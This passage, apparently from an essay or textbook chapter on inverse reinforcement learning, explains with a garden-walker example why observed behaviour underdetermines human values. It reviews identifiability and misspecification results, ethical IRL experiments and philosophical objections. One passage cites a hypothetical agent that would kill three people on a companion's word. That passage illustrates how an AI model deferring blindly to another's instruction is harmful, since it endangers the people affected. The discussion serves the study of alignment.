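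The experiment did much better than the theory guarantees. Abbeel and Ng's theorem shows that about 100,000 demonstrations in such a grid are enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% probability. This guarantee is so loose that it is of little use for deciding how much human behaviour a system would have to observe.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

If c is 3, the walker who crosses on one walk in four has an average return of 7.83, and a learner that copies her or matches her feature expectations gets the same. If the neighbour infers that c is 3 and solves the forward problem, he always goes round and gets 8.1, which is better than she does by her own standards. The whole improvement comes from treating her crossings as mistakes. If she crossed on those days because she was late, always going round would serve her worse than copying would, and the neighbour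 can't tell from her footsteps alone which is true.

Abbeel and Ng's driving results may show the same effect. The policy trained on the driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible spent 13.3% of its time in collisions, compared with the human's 11.7%. The human figure comes from only two minutes of driving, so the difference may be noise.

Clearer evidence came from Daniel Brown and colleagues in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). They argued that earlier methods rarely beat the demonstrator by much because they look for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal. Their method, T-REX, uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a total reward r to each demonstration, and training adjusts it so that the ranking becomes probable under

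P(B is better than A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This formula can work even when the best demonstration is poor, because the network only has to learn what changes as performance improves. RL can then continue in the same direction. On Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

T-REX needs someone to supply the ranking. In a follow-up, D-REX, Brown and colleagues generated the ranking automatically. They cloned the demonstrator and added increasing noise to the clone's actions, assuming that noisier play is worse. Sun and van der Schaar group T-REX with methods that train language models on human preferences, which also learn a reward from comparisons.

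Both methods extrapolate, so the demonstrations cannot confirm that the learned reward is still correct for behaviour better than the best demonstration. With Atari, the researchers could check the policies against the game's own score. An aim such as kindness has no such score, so an observer would find it hard to tell a learner that had surpassed its teachers from one that had gone wrong.

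## Why does behaviour not settle what someone wants?

The neighbour at the garden gate knew the layout, the walker's discount factor and how often she took the worse route, so he only had to infer c, her penalty for trampling the flowers. Someone observing real people has to guess most of what he knew.

Several reward functions could explain the same behaviour, even if people never made mistakes. People do make mistakes, and behaviour alone doesn't show which actions are mistaken. An observer therefore has to assume a model of how rationally people act, and a small error in that model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

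### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a second walker also gets 10 for arriving home and loses c for crossing the flower bed. She loves reaching the first corner of the path, which is worth 4.5 to her, and hates leaving it, which is worth −5. Her return from going round is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the same as the first walker's. The two women therefore make the same choice at the gate, and the neighbour could watch them there for years without finding a difference.

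Her extra rewards are an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). It turns a reward function R₁ into another, R₂:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 where the task ends. In the example, Φ is 5 at the first corner and 0 elsewhere. When the agent leaves a state, it loses whatever shaping reward it gained by entering, and discounting makes the two amounts cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it changes the return of every route from there by the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

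Chance can also make people with different motives behave the same way. Suppose a gardener watches the flower bed half of the time, at random. One walker loses 3 units of reward whenever she tramples the flowers. Another loses 6 if the gardener sees her and nothing otherwise. Both lose 3 on average, so they behave identically, although only the first cares about the flowers.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown when an observer has unlimited data of various kinds. In these results, "noisy" means that the chance of a mistake follows an exponential formula like the one in Bayesian IRL:

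| What the observer knows | What the observer can't determine |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete routes | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting points, and rewards in places nobody can reach |
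| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of route | Only rewards for events that can't happen |

We can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones, just as we learned more about c from the walker's lapses than from perfect behaviour, but only if the formula for the mistakes is exactly right.

Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. If a machine only has to choose routes in the garden where the neighbour did his watching, either account of the gardener leads it to the right one. But if the gardener goes on holiday, the first walker still goes round and the second walks across the flowers. The data would also fit a penalty of x when the gardener is there and 6 − x when he isn't, for any x, so the penalty in the empty garden could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of actions differ from those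 in the original environment, the data place essentially no limit on the average reward of an action. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on an action's result as well as on the action.

### Watching in several gardens

The obvious remedy is to watch people in more than one situation. If the walker never makes mistakes and goes round by a three-step path, the neighbour learns only that c is more than 1.9. If he sees her go round when the path takes four steps and cross when it takes five, he knows c is between 2.71 and 3.44. Similarly, observing a garden that the gardener rarely visits would show whether she cares about the flowers or about being seen.

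Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this remedy in 2016. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who sees optimal behaviour in environments covering all possible effects of actions can work out the rewards except for their scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what is optimal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that much less can be enough if the agent's noise is of a known kind. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. The walker who loves the first corner shows why changing the discount factor helps. With γ = 0.5, her return from going round is 4.5 − 2.5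 + 2.5 = 4.5, while the first walker's is only 2.5. If c is 3 and both make mistakes at the rate assumed earlier, she goes round on about 8% of her walks and the first walker on about 1%, so the neighbour can now tell them apart.

Nobody can set a person's discount factor, so in practice an observer would rely on observing choices in different environments. People face many environments in their lives, but nobody has ever had to choose in the situations that only a superintelligent system could bring about.

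### Mistakes and aims

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the person gets from aims to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. The observer knows the person's complete policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

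p(R) = π

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces π. The following pairs all fit a walker who goes round:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | +10 for getting home, −3 for trampling flowers |
| Chooses the worst route | −10 for getting home, +3 for trampling flowers |
| Goes round whatever she wants | 0 for everything |
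| Takes the largest immediate reward | +1 for each step she actually takes, 0 for any other |

In the second row, she wants to trample the flowers and never get home, but she always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants. This explanation is absurd, but it fits every step she takes. Watching her in more gardens wouldn't rule it out, because a planner that always chooses the worst route according to the reversed rewards predicts her behaviour correctly in every garden.

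The same problem affects an observer who uses probabilities. Suppose the neighbour again considers values of 0, 3 and 6 for c equally likely, but believes that the walker tends to choose the worse route. He uses the same formula for her mistakes with the sign of the returns reversed:

| c | Chance of going round | Probability after one detour | Probability after three detours | After three detours, if she tends to choose the better route |
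|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 0.69 |

After three detours, he is almost certain that she doesn't care about the flowers. An observer who makes the usual assumption almost rules that out on the same evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that has no idea which planner is right. The result concerns regret, the return lost by not following the best policy. For any policy the machine chooses, some possible reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the machine must turn left or right, and the person gets +1 for one direction and −1 for the other. If it picks a direction, its regret may be 2, while tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, the lowest it can guarantee.

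### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue that this doesn't single out the true pair:

1. Take the shortest pair that fits the person's behaviour, whatever it is. A short extra program can apply its planner to its reward and so calculate the policy.
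2. From the policy, another short program can build the planner that ignores rewards, or the reward function that gives +1 for whatever the person does.
3. These empty explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one.

The reversed pair is even easier to build, since a program only has to change two signs. Its complexity is therefore close to that of the true pair.

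Under a prior like AIXI's, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely, so even a small difference in description length could favour the true pair over its opposite. But the size and even the direction of that difference depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that some contrived languages would make their claim false. The choice between a person's aims and their exact opposites shouldn't depend on which programming language is used.

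Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the empty explanations are much simpler than the true one. They argue mainly that a realistic planner has to contain a huge amount of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, so choosing one planner takes information that isn't in the behaviour. This is plausible, but the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

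### Small errors in the rationality model

In practice, researchers avoid the theorem by assuming a planner, usually one that is optimal or makes random mistakes. The question is then how much harm a wrong assumption does.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any departure from it, while the noisy model used in Bayesian IRL is much more robust. If a person takes every available action at least occasionally but takes the best ones most often, an observer using the noisy model will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, even if the person's mistakes follow quite a different pattern from the one the model assumes. This result assumes unlimited data and an observer who knows the effects of actions and the discount factor.

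The result doesn't help with mistakes that people make most of the time. Suppose the walker has a c of 3 and wants to spare the flowers, but gives in to temptation and crosses the bed on three walks in four. The odds of her going round are 1 to 3, so the neighbour calculates c as 1.9 − ln 3, or about 0.8. A machine with that value would mistake her lapses for what she wants and cross the bed every time, which is more often than she does.

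Skalse and Abate also show that misjudging how sensitive a person's choices are to the return does no harm when all the rewards are estimated together. If the neighbour watches in enough gardens to estimate both rewards, doubling the assumed sensitivity halves them, to 5 and 1.5, and the ranking of routes stays the same. In the earlier calculation, he had fixed the reward for getting home at 10, so the error had to go into c, which changed from about 3 to 2.45.

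Errors in the discount factor are more serious. In their 2022 paper, the two researchers wrote that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to similar policies. Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that nothing guarantees this. They measure the distance between two reward functions as

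d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

where s removes potential shaping and shifts between an action's possible results, and then scales what is left to length 1. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions that have nothing to do with each other are about 0.71 apart. For any error in the discount factor, however small, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be at least 0.5. The same is true of any error about the effects of actions.

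Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the neighbour assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and the reward function he infers includes +450 for reaching the first corner and −500 for leaving it. These cancel exactly at 0.9, but if the walker's real discount factor is 0.89, they leave 450 − 445 = 5 in favour of the path. A walker with a c of 1 should cross, for a return of 9 against 7.9, but a machine using the inferred reward would send her round because of the extra 5.

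No sensible observer would believe that a garden corner matters that much to anyone. The theorem covers the worst case over all reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid it, as long as the true reward is still among them. That condition is easier to meet for gardens than for human values. The error is very likely to occur, because published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, and there is considerable evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor at all.

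Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable when an observer sees only a limited number of actions. Under the usual noisy models, two people can behave almost identically while having almost completely opposite reward functions. But this difference can matter little in practice. A walker with a c of 2 goes round on 52% of her walks, and one with a c of 1.8 on 48%. In a garden with only this choice, their reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders, so the distance between the two functions is 1. Yet either walker would lose only 0.1 by taking the wrong route. The problem is more worrying when the stakes are high and people choose almost at random because the matter is hard to judge.

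Experiments suggest that better models of human bias help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues tested many such models from psychology in 2021. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the way to the flower bed was locked, the observer can learn nothing about c from the walker's detour. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that such mistakes are catastrophic in some cases.

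In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, published on the Alignment Forum in 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that we wouldn't know how to find even a reasonable approximation to what a person wants if we had unlimited computing power and knew what the person would do in any situation. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a complete record of the person's behaviour already predicts perfectly, and it includes the person's mistakes. A machine that copies this behaviour will do about as well as the person. Doing better requires identifying which actions were mistakes, and more accurate predictions wouldn't reveal that.

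For a narrow task, a crude model of error may be good enough. An observer can treat a chess player's blunders as noise because nobody doubts that the player wants to win. Christiano's argument matters more for a machine meant to far outperform humans at a task like running a country, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### Learning people's biases

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data instead. They represented the planner as a neural network and tried two ways around the theorem. In one, the machine first learned the planner on tasks where it already knew the demonstrator's reward. In the other, they started with a near-rational planner and then adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

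In the study, learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But a neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Skalse and Abate cite the study as evidence that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

Better neural networks might remove that drawback, but both methods would still rely on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. In one method, an experimenter could pay walkers to get home as fast as possible, so that their reward is known, and record their mistakes. The machine would then have to assume that they make the same mistakes when they pursue their own aims. The other method starts from a nearly rational planner, so it relies on people being nearly rational. Both assumptions seem reasonable when people are finding their way home, but less so when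 they are choosing a career or a government.

### Asking people, and looking inside

As well as watching the walker, the neighbour could ask her whether she minds about the flowers. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open. But most of the sources they studied leave similar things open in a fixed environment, so a second environment may be more useful than a second kind of data.

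*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with demonstrations. Given a list of relevant values, the method learns what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The researchers tested it in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road simulation, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. For example, if the fastest route is usually also the safest, choosing it doesn't show whether the driver cares about speed or safety. Simulated agents are a much easier test than people, because their behaviour follows rules that the researchers chose.

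The theorem also applies to answers to questions, because answering is behaviour. Someone may lie, misunderstand the question or not know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values. In another study, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An observer therefore needs a model of how answers relate to aims, as he does for actions. Asking is still useful, since people's mistakes in answering may differ from their mistakes in acting. For example, the walker who gives in to temptation most mornings can say she wishes she didn't.

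How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win so that he feels flattered, and be trusting his confidence. Her call fits both aims, though they are exact opposites. If you could read the procedure in her head, you would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But you would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and deciding that takes further assumptions.

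### The assumptions people already share

People infer each other's aims all the time and often agree about them. Anyone who sees a man run after a bus and miss it will conclude that he wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to people too. We must therefore share assumptions, which we can't have learned from behaviour alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a small set that would let a machine infer the rest.

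Such assumptions can be modest. If the neighbour assumes that the walker takes the better route more often than the worse one, he can rule out the possibility that she hates her home and always fails to avoid it. The 2022 result about the noisy model implies that he can then also recover the right optimal policies, provided that people choose the best action most often in every situation. The assumption fails for tempted walkers, so he needs a further one, such as that what people want when they are calm should count for more.

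A machine could also try to learn the assumptions from the judgements people make about one another in novels, court records and everyday gossip. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, because someone would have decided in advance to treat those judgements as evidence about aims. The method would probably work well where people agree, as they would about a man running after a bus. It would work less well where their judgements conflict, as they did in a study, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, of how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. The machine would then need a way to decide whose judgement to follow, and neither group's behaviour could settle that.

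## Can ethical goals be learned from what people do?

Researchers have used IRL to teach machines simple ethical norms, mostly in small games where they could supply the missing assumptions. Judging these experiments requires separating what the researchers built in from what the machine learned from the demonstrations.

### A Pac-Man that spares ghosts

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to learn an unstated rule by watching others follow it. They used Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special capsule, Pac-Man can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The unstated rule was not to eat the ghosts.

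The 100 demonstrations came from a program instead of people. The researchers trained a player with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. They then applied IRL with four features. For comparison, they did the same with a player that simply wanted points:

| Feature | Points in the game | Inferred from ordinary play | Inferred from ghost-sparing play |
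|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Winning | +500 | +138.8 | +55.1 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +282.5 | −970.6 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.2 | −234.3 |

The inferred weights are in thousandths, so only their proportions matter. The sign for eating a ghost is right in both cases. A policy trained on the last column ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points on average, out of a maximum of 1,370 without eating ghosts.

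The inferred size of the penalty is much less reliable. For the player that produced the demonstrations, the penalty for eating a ghost was at most twice the reward for winning, but the inferred weights put it at nearly 18 times that reward. The player hardly ever ate a ghost, so its games could not show how many points would have led it to eat one.

Noothigattu and colleagues then trained a second program to switch between the ghost-sparing policy and one that only maximised points. A number λ between 0 and 1 set the weight of the norm relative to the score. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was 0.22 or above. The demonstrations did not determine λ, so a person still had to decide how much the norm mattered.

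Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to calling the result moral. The inferred rewards mix game points with the penalty for eating ghosts, so they provide no separate moral standard for judging what Pac-Man does. The objection seems right, because the same algorithm also learned from ordinary play that eating ghosts was good, and only the researchers' choice of demonstrations made not eating them the ethical lesson.

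### Demonstrators who disagree

In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) combined the norms of several demonstrators. In their main test, an agent had 50 steps to deliver packages in a grid that also contained dirty tiles, people who needed help, and vases that broke if the agent stepped on them. One artificial demonstrator helped people and another cleaned tiles, but both avoided the vases. A neural network inferred a separate reward function from each demonstrator.

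The agent then learned how to weigh these aims by showing a judge 25 pairs of its own attempts and asking which was better. It predicted the judge's answers with the formula that T-REX uses to compare demonstrations, giving each attempt A the score w · r(A), where r(A) lists the attempt's total reward under each aim and w holds the unknown weights. Suppose A scores 3 for helping and 1 for cleaning, B scores 1 for helping and 3 for cleaning, and the agent initially assigns equal probability to two sets of weights, either 0.8 for helping and 0.2 for cleaning or the reverse. The formula gives a 77% chance that the judge prefers A under the first weights and a 23% chance under the second. If the judge picks A, the probability of the first weights rises to 77%, and after three such answers it reaches 97%.

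The judge was also a program, with fixed priorities such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. Most of the trained agents came close to the ratio they were supposed to learn, but the match became much worse when one answer in ten was random.

In another test, the judge always preferred the attempt that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both demonstrators had avoided them and the method does not allow negative weights. An agent can therefore learn a norm that all the demonstrators follow, even from a malicious judge. Peschl and colleagues add that this protection works only if all the inferred reward functions lead to safe behaviour.

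MORAL relies on one judge to resolve the disagreement between the demonstrators, and gives that judge an efficient way to do it. The researchers acknowledge that technical methods alone can't determine which values a machine should have.

### Altruism in an online kitchen

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as possible. A second chef, secretly controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions and kept signalling for help. The player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but lost cooking time by doing so.

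In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers used IRL to infer a reward function for each group, using features they had designed for the game. Both groups valued having onions in their own pot. The reward function inferred from Latino participants assigned a higher value to an onion on the bridge or in the other chef's hands.

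These differences carried over to six kitchens with new layouts. The researchers also tested the two reward functions in a task where an agent with a regular income could keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. The agent with the rewards inferred from Latino participants donated more often. But the researchers had linked the two tasks by hand, by treating "the other chef has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource". They did not ask people to do the donation task, so we don't know whether the two groups would differ there. Oliveira and colleagues mention that Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game differently when it was described in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

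Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that he expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data about each culture. The results suggest this will be difficult. Judging by the averages and spreads in the study, group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people shared. Participants who received help in the second round roughly doubled their sharing in the third. A minute of help therefore affected sharing at least as much as cultural background did, and a machine would infer a different level of altruism depending on which round supplied its data.

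### Learning what a value means

The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested in simulations comes closest to learning ethical concepts, because it learns both what a named value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. The researchers name a value, such as "sustainability", and experts compare pairs of options by how well each serves it. A neural network turns these comparisons into a reward function for that value.

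In their example, a driver can take a city route with a time cost of 1.8 and a fuel cost of 2.0, or a motorway with a time cost of 2.1 and a fuel cost of 1.2. If she weights time twice as heavily as fuel, the total cost is 5.6 for the city and 5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the slower motorway even though time matters more to her. The weights mean little without the units, because if fuel costs were measured in units twice as large, they would be 1.0 and 0.6, and a driver with the same weights would choose the city.

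The method also assumes that everyone understands each value roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit this is not always true. Fairness, for instance, can mean balanced give-and-take or an equal division of work.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the machine learned |
|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Four features, including ghosts eaten | That eating ghosts is bad |
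| Peschl and colleagues | Types of object, demonstrators with fixed aims, and a judge | What each demonstrator sought, and the judge's priorities |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Features such as an onion on the bridge | How much each group valued each feature |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Names of values, and comparisons for each value | What earns reward under each value, and each agent's weights |

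None of these systems discovered an ethical concept on its own. The first and third learned weights for features that people had chosen, and the second learned which of several marked objects mattered. The fourth learned more, but only because experts had already judged which options served each value. A language model might fill this gap, since it has learned many ethical concepts from text. But those concepts would come from what people have written about ethics, and people's behavior would only help determine how much weight each one gets.

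### What people do and what they ought to do

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without justifying the step. Using IRL to learn ethical goals seems to risk the same mistake. If most people in a town take bribes, a reward function inferred from their conduct describes what they seek, but it doesn't follow that anyone should help them get it.

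Uncertainty about the reward function does not remove this problem. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a 2016 example by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. The reward is 1 for baking if baking is right, 3 for killing if killing is right, and nothing for a wrong guess. If the two possibilities are equally likely, baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5 and killing at once has an expected reward of 1.5. Asking a companion first and acting on the answer has an expected reward of 2, so the best policy is to ask. But the agent will then kill three people if the companion tells it to, because it relies on the companion to learn what is ethical.

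Russell has a good reply to the simplest version of Hume's objection. In *Human Compatible*, he imagines an official who takes bribes because he can't otherwise afford to send his children to university. A machine that studied him would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, not that it should take bribes itself, and could look for a way to help that harms nobody else. The "ought" in Russell's proposal comes from the machine's designers, who decide that it should satisfy human preferences, and behaviour is only evidence of what those preferences are.

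This works when the aim is decent and only the means are bad, but some people want others to suffer. Russell discusses a proposal by the economist John Harsanyi to give such preferences no weight. The rule is reasonable, but nobody could infer it from the behaviour of people who have those preferences. Oliveira and colleagues face the same difficulty, because a machine that learns a community's values could also learn its prejudices. They suggest filtering what the machine learns and does, which requires someone to decide what counts as a prejudice. An earlier version of their study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), described a universal moral code for AI as "difficult or even impossible" to construct. A filter that applied to every community would be a small part of such a code.

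In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values, because people form preferences partly by applying their values to a situation, and a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons for the ranking.

The walker shows why these reasons matter. Suppose the flower bed is muddy and a sign threatens a fine for crossing it. Her detour could express respect for the gardener, fear of the fine or concern for her shoes. In the original garden, all three motives send her the same way, but they lead to different choices elsewhere:

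| New situation | Respect for the gardener | Fear of a fine | Concern for her shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there to enforce the fine | Goes round | Crosses | Goes round |
| The gardener invites her to cross | Crosses | Crosses | Goes round |
| Frost has hardened the mud | Goes round | Goes round | Crosses |

Only the first motive is ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar point about donating to Doctors Without Borders. Someone who donates because people are dying has responded well to the situation, while someone who donates to look good has not, even though both donations help equally. A player who shared an onion in the online kitchen might likewise have been generous, tired of the other chef's signals, or indifferent to a score that earned no extra pay.

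Observing all three new situations would distinguish between the walker's possible motives, but only if the observer had included the gardener's permission among the features. The best reply is that people also reveal their reasons when they explain, apologise, praise and blame, although a machine would have to judge which explanations to believe.

### Falling short of one's own ideals

Many people eat more meat, give less to charity or lose their temper more often than they think they should. A machine that served the preferences revealed by their behavior would help them continue doing these things.

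One response is to infer what people would want under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the most ambitious proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A machine would work out what humanity would wish for if people were better informed, could think faster and were more like the people they want to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed. People's present behaviour would be evidence of what they want now, and the machine would have to calculate how their wishes would change under those conditions.

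Bostrom discusses the idea at length in *Superintelligence*. It is attractive partly because it leaves room for moral progress. A machine that locked in the values of an earlier century would have preserved slavery, and we presumably have serious moral faults of our own. The idea could also reduce conflict over who controls the machine. A religious conservative and a secular humanist might both accept the procedure because each expects that the other would agree with them after learning more.

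At least one of them would be wrong about that, and the proposal does not guarantee that people's idealised wishes would agree on much. Bostrom also points out that someone has to choose whose wishes the machine starts from and how much agreement it needs before it acts. Even unanimous idealised wishes might not be morally right. He considers instead instructing the machine to do what is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. This avoids treating human wishes as the final authority, but it works only if there are moral truths that a machine could discover and that people are willing to live with.

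Idealisation is also harder to check than ordinary IRL. An observer can test a prediction about what the walker will do tomorrow, but not one about what she would do if she were better informed and more patient. If hearing the same arguments in a different order would lead her to different conclusions, her behaviour can't show which conclusions are really hers.

Modest forms of idealisation are much easier to defend. Suppose the walker goes round the bed because she thinks it is full of seedlings, when the gardener has already moved them. A machine that assumes she would cross if she knew this is only correcting a factual mistake, and she could confirm it when told. The machine could also help her resist a temptation she has said she wants to resist. In both cases it goes beyond what she does, but she can still say that it is wrong. Full idealisation removes this check, because people today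 may not recognise the wishes of their wiser selves.

### Whose values count, and for how much

Suppose two walkers don't care about flowers. Each gains 1.9 by crossing, the difference between returns of 10 and 8.1. The first crossing ruins the bed, which lowers the gardener's reward by 3. The three people's total reward is therefore 3.8 − 3 = 0.8 higher if both walkers cross.

This sum assumes that the three people's numbers are in the same units, and their behaviour doesn't show that they are. If the gardener's rewards were all twice as large, his best choices would stay the same, but the total would be 3.8 − 6 = −2.2, so the walkers should go round. An observer could assume that everyone is equally prone to mistakes and use the error rate as a common unit. People who choose decisively would then count for more than people who hesitate, which is hard to justify.

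Adding up people's rewards is nevertheless hard to avoid. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the machine's do too, and the machine is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, then its reward function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Russell uses this theorem to support machines that serve many people at once, but it does not specify the weights. Peschl and colleagues faced the same problem and divided each demonstrator's rewards by the return that the demonstrator's own policy earned. This is a sensible way to put rewards on a similar scale before a judge sets the weights. Using it as a rule for a society would be a substantial ethical decision, because it would give someone with modest wishes as much influence as someone with enormous ones.

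A weighted sum also includes only those whose preferences the machine can infer. Future generations have no behavior to observe yet, and animals' behavior reveals very little about their preferences on most of the decisions that affect them. Both groups would count only to the extent that the designers include them or living people care about them.

Oliveira and colleagues avoid some of this by proposing that each AI system learn the values of the community where it works. This suits an assistant whose actions affect only that community, but it works less well for a superintelligent system whose actions affect everyone. Members of a community also disagree with each other. In the kitchen experiment, both groups varied so widely that many White participants must have shared more than many Latino participants. A system that learned its group's average would misrepresent most members to some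 degree.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should follow standards that suit its role, as a doctor or a judge does, rather than aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. The people it affects should negotiate those standards. This requires less agreement than a complete ranking of outcomes, since people who disagree deeply about how to live can still agree that an assistant shouldn't lie to them. But it is hard to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. A superintelligent system's role is also less clear than a doctor's or a judge's, because existing roles are meant for people who aren't vastly more capable than everyone else.

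The case for Russell's approach is strongest where people's values mostly agree. Nearly everyone wants to avoid disease, pain and the loss of their family, and the vase experiment suggests how a shared norm can hold despite disagreement about other things. A machine could do a lot of good by acting only on such preferences. But any large benefit has to reach some people before others, and people who agree that disease is bad still disagree about who should be treated first.

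### Rights, duties and a single sum

Even one person's ethics may not fit a reward function. In the garden, a penalty of c = 3 keeps the walker off the flower bed only while getting home is worth less than 3 / 0.19, or about 15.8. If someone at home needs urgent help and arriving is worth 20, she maximizes reward by crossing, which is the right result for flowers. But most people think that some rights cannot be outweighed in this way, and that no number of slightly shorter walks would justify killing someone.

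A designer could try an enormous penalty. Suppose c is a billion and the path runs beside the bed, with a one-in-a-million chance of slipping onto it. The expected penalty for taking the path is then about 1,000, and a walker who maximises expected return will never go home. Even with an ordinary penalty, adding up violations gives odd results. If trampling the bed now would save her from trampling it on each of the next two steps, she maximises her return by doing it, since a loss of 3 now is smaller than 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.13 later. Many philosophers think that a duty forbids the act itself, rather than requiring her to keep the total number of violations low.

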